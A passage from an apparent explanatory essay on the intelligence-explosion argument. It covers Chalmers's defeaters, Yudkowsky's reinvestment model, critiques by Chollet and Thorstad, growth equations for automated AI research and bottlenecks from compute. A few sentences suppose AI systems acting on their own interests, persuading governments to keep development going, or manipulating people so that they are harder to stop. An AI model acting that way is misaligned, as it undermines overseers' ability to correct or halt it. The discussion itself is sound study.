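This version avoids the dispute about general intelligence, but its second condition is still the proportionality thesis, applied to a single skill. The narrower thesis is easier to test, because it is much clearer what it would mean to measure skill at AI R&D than to measure intelligence in general.

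### What could stop it

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three classes. *Structural obstacles* prevent any capacity from amplifying itself. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, people might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might diminish. *Correlation obstacles* allow an explosion but make it uninteresting, for instance if programming skill improved greatly but the ability to solve scientific or social problems did not. *Manifestation obstacles*, the defeaters, arise when systems could create better successors but don't.

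The definition of a defeater is deliberately narrow, because if it covered anything that might prevent an intelligence explosion, "there will be an explosion, absent defeaters" would be true whatever happened. Chalmers divides defeaters into *situational* ones, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money, and *motivational* ones. These could include a lack of interest in building better AI, or a deliberate effort to prevent it. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, perhaps because they realise that creating them isn't in their interests.

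Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though far from certain. He once asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent AI+. The consensus was that it would not, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

### Returns on thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats premise 4 as a question about investment. An AI system can devote some of its thinking to getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then allow more or better thinking. Yudkowsky calls this *cognitive reinvestment* and asks whether the returns are large enough to keep it going.

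His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round is called k. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

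The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Without them k would have been 0.9946, which is below 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same multiplication factor can therefore produce a controlled experiment or a disaster, depending on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky calls an AI system "prompt critical" if it can sustain its improvement on short timescales without first building new chip factories. He offers the reactor as a simple example of feedback, not as evidence about AI, and describes three possible cases.

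| Case | Returns | Reason to expect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | k below 1 | Each further gain in performance needs exponentially more computing power | Better AI leads to little further progress |
| Combustion | k slightly above 1 | The world economy reinvests its discoveries, and for decades has grown roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the work |
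| Explosion | k well above 1, with short rounds | AI can improve its own speed, size and algorithms, which people have never been able to do with their brains | AI soon leaves human abilities far behind |

Yudkowsky expects the explosion, partly because of evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it should have if each gain in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. These gains also came without any reinvestment, since natural selection never used the mind of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutation.

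This is reasonable evidence against a sharp rise in difficulty just below the human level. But selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, as Yudkowsky accepts, so later gains could have required more effort even if they took a similar number of years. He also has to assume that what was fairly easy for evolution won't be hard for engineers. He supports this with the example of the wheel, which engineers use everywhere and evolution has almost never produced. But fossils can't give a value of k for AI research or show how hard it is to improve minds beyond the human level.

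### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning software, disputed premise 1 in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that general intelligence does not exist. Human minds specialise in being human, just as octopus minds specialise in being octopuses, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned no writing and met few intellectual challenges. Chollet thought a mind could become more intelligent only if its body and surroundings developed along with it. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

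Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky points out that most of those possible problems have no pattern at all. If every sequence of coin flips is equally likely, then a thousand heads in a row give no reason to expect another. In the real world they do, and some methods exploit this better than others. A rule named after Laplace gives the probability of heads, after M heads and N tails, as

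(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about two-thirds that the next toss is heads. It works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73% heads. A person is more general still, and would notice a coin strictly alternating between heads and tails, a pattern the rule can't detect. The theorem gives no reason to think that people are the most general learners possible.

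MIRI answers Chollet's point about culture with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. Human Go players depend on centuries of inherited games and on strong opponents, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. MIRI also asks why Chollet's argument wouldn't prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees, whose intelligence also depends on their surroundings.

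These replies refute the claim that no mind can go far beyond the culture that produced it. They are weaker against the claim that surroundings limit how fast a mind can improve. Go is unusually convenient because a computer can simulate the whole game and tell exactly who has won. AI research is only partly like this. A program can check immediately whether code runs, but testing whether a new training method works may take a large experiment.

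Another of Chollet's objections bears on premise 4. He wrote that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, because civilisation as a whole does the real work, with its books, computers and institutions. MIRI answers with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers for their experiments. Yudkowsky guesses that progress might then be 50 times faster, with the rest of the advantage lost in waiting. If he is right, a year of progress would take about a week, so the argument could still hold even if most of the advantage were lost.

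Chollet's last main point was that self-improving systems, such as science, tend in practice to grow linearly or level off. MIRI replies that the world economy has grown exponentially. Yudkowsky largely agrees about the recent history of science, but he blames bureaucracy and doesn't expect a single unified AI system to have the same trouble. He gives little evidence for that explanation, and others attribute the slowdown to new ideas becoming harder to find, which would affect machines too.

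### Would one system pull ahead?

Premise 4 says that improvements increase "their" power to find the next, which leaves open who benefits. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question in late 2008. As Yudkowsky summarises his opponent's view, the economist Robin Hanson thinks that progress comes from a great many innovations spread across the economy. No single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and the arrival of AI systems as able as people wouldn't change that. An AI system that found an improvement would gain more by selling it to thousands of others than by keeping it secret, much as a novelist earns more by selling books than by hoarding them. (Yudkowsky adds that Hanson had not confirmed the summary.)

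Hanson objects to the idea that one system improves itself in isolation and leaves everyone else behind, but his position is compatible with a dramatic acceleration. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson predicts a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years.

Yudkowsky replies that this depends on how easily improvements spread. China has grown faster than Australia because it can import knowledge that other countries have already developed. Chimpanzees never caught up with early humans this way because human genetic improvements could not pass to another species. AI systems would be more like separate species if their designs were incompatible and their owners kept the best methods secret. A seven-day lead could then become decisive if abilities rose steeply enough during that week. Still, he says open-source chess programs improved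 faster by sharing their algorithms, and that this moved him towards Hanson's view.

A powerful feedback loop would not be enough on its own to produce a single dominant system. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that self-improvement would also have to be the fastest route to better AI. If a system gained more from outside discoveries than from its own, its rivals could use those discoveries too. The current evidence seems to fit Hanson's view better, since Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. But this is weak evidence about the future, because a small lead may grow once AI does most of the research.

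### Can the growth last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines have general intelligence and may approach the human level, but he argues that premise 4 rests on "undersupported" assumptions about growth. He gives five reasons for doubt. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. One slow part of a process can hold up all the others. Resources and the laws of physics limit growth. Enormous increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in performance.

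He also has a good example in world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and the projection Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth can accelerate for decades and then slow down, so a few fast turns of the loop would not show that many more will follow.

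Thorstad then questions the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and an average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Skeptics can accept that the thesis held then and still doubt that it holds over many generations. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Restricting the thesis to design ability doesn't save the example, because it is not clear that Turing's machines could design anything.

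These criticisms of the Turing example are convincing, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support in Chalmers's article. But they don't show that the thesis is false. Progress can speed up even as discoveries become harder, if the ability to make them grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already include this growing difficulty. Physical limits mean that growth must end, but it need not end near the human level. MIRI compares citing such limits to arguing that a supernova must be harmless because its temperature is finite.

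The argument from performance depends partly on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites chess and Go programs, whose ratings have risen linearly while their computing power has grown exponentially. On the usual rating scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead corresponds to about a hundred to one. The same progress is therefore linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Chalmers had already recognized that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. Premise 4 needs a measure of how much a gain helps with the next round of AI research, which chess ratings can't provide.

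Thorstad also rejects a stronger hypothesis than an intelligence explosion requires, namely that growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Much of his criticism would not apply to a burst that fit ten years of AI progress into one year and then leveled off, but such a burst could still transform the world. Chalmers points out that greater speed and numbers could also take machines far beyond people, even if intelligence itself had nearly reached its limit.

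### Does the machine have to be better at everything?

"Every kind of thinking" matters in Good's argument only because it includes designing machines. Replacing premises 1 and 2 with the single claim that machines will surpass humans at AI R&D would leave the remaining steps just as strong. Yudkowsky calls Good's condition "sufficient, but far more than necessary".

His best example is natural selection, which has no foresight but still produced the human brain. By one estimate, this took between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms. A huge amount of searching can therefore make up for a lack of intelligence. An AI system might start the loop with better judgment than natural selection and many more attempts than human engineers could make.

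Yudkowsky tries to set bounds on how capable a system must be for the loop to work. The lower bound is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Engineers can apply the compiler to itself, but the new version only runs faster and finds the same improvements as before, so the gain comes once. The upper bound is an AI equivalent of many copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, all thinking very fast about computer science. If they couldn't build something better than themselves, people couldn't either. Yudkowsky guesses that the threshold lies between the two, well short of superiority in every field.

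AI R&D includes many kinds of work, such as choosing experiments, writing and repairing large programs, interpreting ambiguous results and deciding which projects to abandon. If machines did nine-tenths of this work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go ten times faster and then stay at that pace, however much the machines improved. To speed up research further, AI would have to take over the remaining tenth as well, though it could do so by being faster than people, even if it were no better.

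The loop might produce general superiority later. A system that excelled at AI R&D could create other systems that excelled at biology or law, even if it knew little about either subject. Chalmers makes this point about H. A correlation obstacle could prevent this, since skill at building AI may transfer well to subjects in which a computer can check the answers, but poorly to those in which even experts disagree about what a good answer is.

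If machines were better than people at everything, the loop would have more sources of improvement. Software gains might run out, but machines that surpassed people in physics and engineering could keep the loop going by improving hardware. They would also have larger effects outside AI. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, which would require great ability in many sciences.

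General superiority also affects premise 5, because machines that were better than people at business and politics could overcome some of the defeaters by raising money, securing energy supplies and persuading governments to let the work continue. Yudkowsky notes that a system could be very good at computer science before it is any good at manipulating people. Such a system might start an intelligence explosion but would be easier to stop.

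## When each discovery speeds up the next: the mathematics

Premise 4 is that each improvement increases the power to find the next, but it leaves open by how much and how soon. We can work out both with an equation that economists developed to explain how research makes an economy more productive. Recent authors have adapted it by replacing the human researchers with AI systems, so that research improves the software and better software does more research. In this version, whether progress speeds up or fades depends on a single ratio, r, which people can try to estimate before AI does all the research.

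### Longer or shorter doublings

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the idea with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). At first, a fixed amount of hardware can run one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month. Better software means the researcher needs less hardware, but doesn't make it cleverer. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same hardware can run two researchers.

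Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The next doubling then takes six papers, which two researchers can write in three months. The one after takes 18 papers, which four researchers can write in four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle".

Suppose each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the following batch in just over a month. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. The infinite series 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … adds up to eight months, so the toy model reaches infinity eight months after it starts. If each doubling instead took exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential.

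Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

### The growth equation

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.

The simplest assumption is that each researcher improves the software by a fixed percentage a year. In suitable units, this gives

dA/dt = A · E.

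A team of constant size would then produce exponential growth forever. This is too optimistic if researchers make the easy discoveries first. To allow for that, divide the growth by A^β, where β says how quickly ideas get harder to find:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E.

If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth that a team of fixed size achieves.

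The equation still assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice some of them duplicate each other's work, and some tasks have to wait for others to finish. The exponent λ allows for this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

If λ is 0.5, a team must be four times as large to work twice as fast. The economist Charles Jones introduced an equation of this form in 1995. As long as people do the research, E depends on the number of researchers and grows only as fast as companies can hire them.

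Under full automation, E depends on the software. If A measures how efficiently a model runs, doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. If A measures how efficiently developers can train a model, a higher A gives them a more capable model instead of more copies. The same formula then holds only if doubling A is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable".

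Substituting kA for E gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β).

As the software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, stays the same if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β is called the *returns to research effort*, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

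Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which this section calls p. This section's r and p are above 1 in exactly the same cases but generally have different values. For instance, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is 2 and p is 1.25.

The ratio r also has a meaning while people still do the research. For software to improve at a steady percentage rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. Software quality then doubles λ/β times, or r times, for each doubling of research labour, and there are historical records of both. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 when the work triples each time and about 1.71 when it grows by half.

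When A measures efficiency, the equation describes growth in the number of workers rather than in their intelligence. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

For human researchers, λ is probably below 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort. Machines might do better. In an afterthought to *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) argued that making a machine n times larger would multiply its scientific productivity by much more than n. People can share their ideas only by talking and writing, while the parts of one machine could have rapid access to everything in the others. This would put λ above 1, which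 is a reasonable guess for a single enormous mind but less so for a million copies of a language model that send each other text.

The evidence on β is much better. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate that research achieves divided by the number of researchers. Its best-known example is computer chips. For decades, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years, but maintaining that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

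In a 2017 version of the paper, they put this decline in research productivity at 6.8% a year. The decline was about 5% a year for crop yields, and they found that research productivity had fallen similarly for cancer and heart disease. Among the companies they examined, it fell by an average of about 10% a year, with declines at more than 85% of them. They also found a decline across the whole US economy, which suggests that new fields had not made up for falling research productivity in older ones. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while productivity growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

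These figures show that β is above 0, but they don't show that r is below 1. In the chip example, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the same roughly four decades, so r is about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI systems, between 2006 and 2022. For the economy as a whole, r appears to be below 1, since income per person has grown more slowly than research effort.

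The values of r for chips are probably too high for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Bloom and colleagues measure research by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, but Chan and colleagues point out that such an explosion would add only labour. Thorstad's objection that discoveries get harder could be true whether or not research accelerates. Chip research became much harder, but it would still have accelerated if better chips had automatically produced a proportionate increase in chip researchers.

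### How fast would it accelerate?

To gauge the speed, Chan and colleagues use estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Averaged over three fields of AI research, the estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

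Software progress currently doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so that is the length of the first doubling. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up their lengths:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then software quality has risen about 500-fold, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

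The same series has a finite sum, about 19 months, even if it never ends. In this model, infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the two months after the tenfold mark. The model isn't credible that far out. Its account of the first year or so doesn't depend on the infinity, but something the equation leaves out would have to slow the growth within about two months of the tenfold mark, if not before.

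The example also depends on a strange value of λ, 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster, as though extra people reduced duplication instead of adding to it. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly. The table varies λ and β while holding r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

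| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until the pace is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 months |

If researchers duplicate a lot of each other's work, then, the same r gives a much slower acceleration.

On the other hand, the calculation starts at today's pace, with no immediate jump from full automation. Eth and Davidson expect a large jump, because existing hardware could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. They suggest that the doubling time might fall at once from about six months to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, all the times in the table would shrink by a factor of 4.5, and the 17 months would become less than four.

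With such a jump, software could improve dramatically even if progress then fizzled out. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year before progress became much slower. If r were 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

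### Estimates of r

Because r is the number of software doublings per doubling of research, it can in principle be estimated from the growth rates of software quality and research. Ho and Whitfill measured research by counting published papers in each field and took the growth of software quality from earlier studies of training efficiency. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest of the three fields. The 90% credible interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, meaning that under their model r has a 90% probability of lying in that range. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) include values above and below 1, so they allow both outcomes.

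The whole interval for language models is above 1, which appears to support an explosion, but it covers only the uncertainty that the statistical model can represent. Ho and Whitfill had a single average growth rate for software quality in each field instead of a year-by-year record, so they had to assume steady progress. They also needed prior assumptions about the likely values of λ and β to get an answer at all.

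Eth and Davidson had earlier collected estimates for a wider range of software, mostly from Epoch's work.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under simple constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by how much data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles of the true-or-false kind | 3.5 |
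| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is very rough. Eth and Davidson divided the median improvement in algorithms for large problems, 28% a year, by the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. They give more weight to computer vision because it is closest to the leading AI systems. After raising the estimates to allow for gains missing from the data, their best guess was about 1 to 4. They then cut it to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers' computing power grew every year in the period the data cover.

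### Reasons the estimates may be too high

That last correction is the most important. If larger computers produced part of what looks like software progress, as with the transformer, the historical r overstates the researchers' contribution. Eth and Davidson add that each new scale of hardware may have made a new set of easy discoveries possible. If the hardware stayed fixed, researchers would run out of them.

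Ho and Whitfill tried to measure the contribution of compute with data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while they put the improvement in training efficiency at about threefold. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, based on its share of the research budget. In terms of continuous growth rates, this gives

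r ≈ 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This value is already slightly below 1, and it describes a company whose computing power and staff were both growing. If the number of AI researchers grows while compute stays fixed, only the one-third weight on labour counts. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates of r should then be divided by three, which lowers even the 1.9 for language models to about 0.6.

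The factor of three depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for extra compute, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get divergent results from two versions of their model. But this correction is larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1, so a sceptic can accept the historical record and still expect the feedback to fizzle out.

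The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Given infinitely many researchers, it produces infinite progress at once, but real researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish and for one discovery to make the next possible. Economists tested the model on economies in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply the research workforce many times over in a few years, so the equation may not apply. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of the software limits how much additional researchers can achieve at any moment. Ho and Whitfill think this deals with the problem but makes the model harder to estimate.

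Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there. Chan and colleagues point out that progress on fixed hardware must eventually reach computational and physical limits. At the limit, r would be 0, because no amount of research could improve the software. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think the limit lies just above the first systems that can automate AI research. Training such a system will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, so learning algorithms should have a lot of room to improve.

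### Reasons they may be too low

Most estimates cover only the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out *post-training*, which later turns the model into a useful assistant or agent, and the software that gives it access to tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which one such innovation often improved performance in a particular field as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. These gains multiply those from better training algorithms. Eth and Davidson think that including these gains, along with methods that make models run faster, could raise r by up to a factor of two.

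They suggest that new capabilities might raise it by up to another factor of two. The data measure how much more efficiently models could reach an existing level of performance, but people value new models mainly for what the old ones couldn't do. Chan and colleagues also argue that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, so a more capable system could add more to research than any count of equivalent workers suggests. Depending on how one measures A, the effect could also go the other way, since intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency.

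It is also hard to decide which researchers to count. Language models use ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", shortcuts between the layers of a network that were largely inspired by work in computer vision. AI companies also use ideas from universities, whose staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than the companies' own. Counting all these people would lower the measured growth in research input for the same amount of progress, so Ho and Whitfill think the true r could be higher than their estimates.

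They propose running experiments instead of fitting more equations to old data. For example, a company could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and count the useful improvements each group finds. It could also check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Until someone does this, the published estimates are compatible with both acceleration and decline. The outcome depends mostly on how much research slows when compute stops growing.

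### Loops that turn in steps

The calculations so far treat improvement as continuous, as though a slightly better system took over the research at every instant. Ord argues that this makes singular growth look much easier to achieve than it is. Real feedback comes in steps, because a company has to finish an improved system before that system can help with the next one. Sound from a loudspeaker takes about a tenth of a second to reach a microphone 30 metres away, so audio feedback between them also builds in steps. Those steps are too short to matter, but each round of AI improvement can take months.

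In the continuous equation dA/dt = c · A^p, every value of p above 1 leads to a singularity. To see why, add up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of dA takes dA divided by the current speed, so the whole climb from the starting value A₀ to infinity takes

∫ dA / (c · A^p), from A₀ to infinity.

This is finite whenever p is above 1, even if p is only 1.001. Some growth is super-exponential without being singular. If the speed is A · log A, for instance, the integral is infinite, so A stays finite on every date. In continuous models, though, only a narrow range of equations behaves this way.

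Growth in steps gives a different result from continuous growth. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² a year. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the loop instead runs once a year and adds the square of A's current value each time, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. It keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity.

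A singularity therefore requires infinitely many turns in a finite time. Ord proves an exact condition. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, the lengths of successive turns, and let Aₙ be the level of capability after n turns. Growth is singular if and only if both of these hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

Ord calls the condition on the times the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher who divided a finite journey into infinitely many stages. He calls the condition on Aₙ the *boundlessness condition*. The proof is short. If the times have an infinite sum, only finitely many turns fit before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If A has a ceiling, no number of turns can lift it higher. If both conditions hold, infinitely many turns finish by a certain date and carry A past every level.

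Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Suppose the nth turn takes 1/n of a year. The turns get shorter, but 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite sum, so there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth turn instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly shorter, the times have a finite sum, and there is a singularity even if the nth turn adds just 1/n to A. How quickly the turns shrink matters much more for singular growth than explosive gains in each turn.

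Doubling time can't replace generation time in the theorem. A loop that doubles A in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples A in two seconds. If each turn of the loop takes a year but multiplies A by more than the last one did, the doubling time can shrink toward zero while the generation time stays at one year, and A never becomes infinite in finite time.

### Solomonoff's two models

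The doubling times in Solomonoff's speed explosion (2 + 1 + ½ + … years) have a finite sum, and the speed has no ceiling, so the example meets both conditions. Ord points out that this simplified version of the idea works even when progress comes in discrete steps, because faster computers shorten the next step.

Solomonoff's own model was continuous, and it included money. He assumed that the computing power one dollar buys doubles every four years when people alone do the research, and every two years once there are as many machine researchers as human ones. Let c be the size of the whole research community, with its original human size set at 1, x the computing power per dollar, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

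dc/dt = R · x and d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733 · c.

Spending adds researchers, who make the next dollar buy more. If R = 1, which is enough to buy a machine community as large as the human one in a year at the starting price, c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting the budget by 99% therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

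Solomonoff wrote that an infinite result usually means the equations stop being valid near that point, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least 100-fold during the 11 years. The weak point was his assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, for which he admitted having only "a faith based on performance of the past". In the growth equation, he had set β to 0, because he assumed that a community of a given size always halves the cost in the same time. Bloom and colleagues later showed how wrong this was for chips, where steady progress required ever more researchers.

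### When the turns stop getting shorter

The Zeno condition is very hard to meet in practice. Some loops that improve AI, such as replacing the current method of printing the most advanced chips, take decades. Designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own *scaffold*, the program that connects it to tools and organises its work, in seconds, but Ord expects these rewrites to stop producing improvements quickly if the model inside stays the same. AI may shorten all these loops considerably, but each one probably has some minimum length.

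Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about training time. If better algorithms made training 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of three to shorten training and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Each generation could then arrive somewhat faster than the last, and training runs "could eventually approach zero duration". That would satisfy the Zeno condition if the times shrank quickly enough, but it would also require an endless supply of such improvements, which they don't claim exists.

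If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, singular growth is impossible no matter how much each turn achieves. Super-exponential growth is still possible, because each turn can bring a larger percentage gain than the one before. Ord therefore calls it "the default". In continuous models, super-exponential growth rarely avoids a singularity, but in a loop with a minimum generation time it always does.

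The 17-month example changes if improvements arrive in steps. Suppose each turn takes three months, about as long as a large training run, and the improved software becomes available only at the end of the turn. With the same λ, β and initial speed, software quality rises about 18-fold in 18 months, by which time it is close to infinity in the continuous model. The pace becomes ten times faster after about 27 months, when software is nearly 400 times better than at the start. The steps therefore delay the tenfold speed-up by less than a year.

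Ord sketches how a whole explosion might go if each turn improves A by a constant percentage. At first people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, the turns get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth becomes super-exponential. When the turns reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally A approaches a ceiling and levels off. The hardware, the type of algorithm or the available training data could set that ceiling well below perfect intelligence.

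This makes an explosion hard to recognise from its early stages. If a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the growth would be super-exponential. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would be finite on every date. A few months of data can't show whether growth is singular, because that depends on the whole course of the loop. Near the borderline, small errors in measuring r or the generation time can also reverse the prediction. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main phase of training and for later reinforcement learning.

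## What discovery needs besides intelligence

Once AI does all the research, research labour is the only input that grows in the simple growth equation. But researchers also need computers to test ideas, data to train models, people for whatever AI can't yet do, and time for experiments to finish. Better thinking can reduce how much of these a project needs, but it can't supply them. A shortage of any one could hold back the feedback loop even if AI researchers were brilliant and almost free.

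### Compute for experiments

An idea for a better training method is only a guess until someone trains a model with it. AI companies use more computing power on this and other development work than on the final training runs that produce the models they release. They try out ideas at various scales, generate artificial data and train models that they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports this pattern in documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they listed their shares. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024.

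Thinking can make up for scarce compute to some extent, since a careful researcher can design a better experiment or run only the most promising of ten. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers' wages:

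- If σ is 2, the company uses 4 times as much compute per researcher, so compute's share of the budget rises.
- If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much, so compute's share falls.

The same number, σ, determines what happens if AI makes labour abundant while compute stays fixed. If σ is above 1, extra labour can always make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, research effort approaches a limit however much labour is added. If the two inputs start out equally important and σ is 0.5, unlimited labour only doubles research effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times faster.

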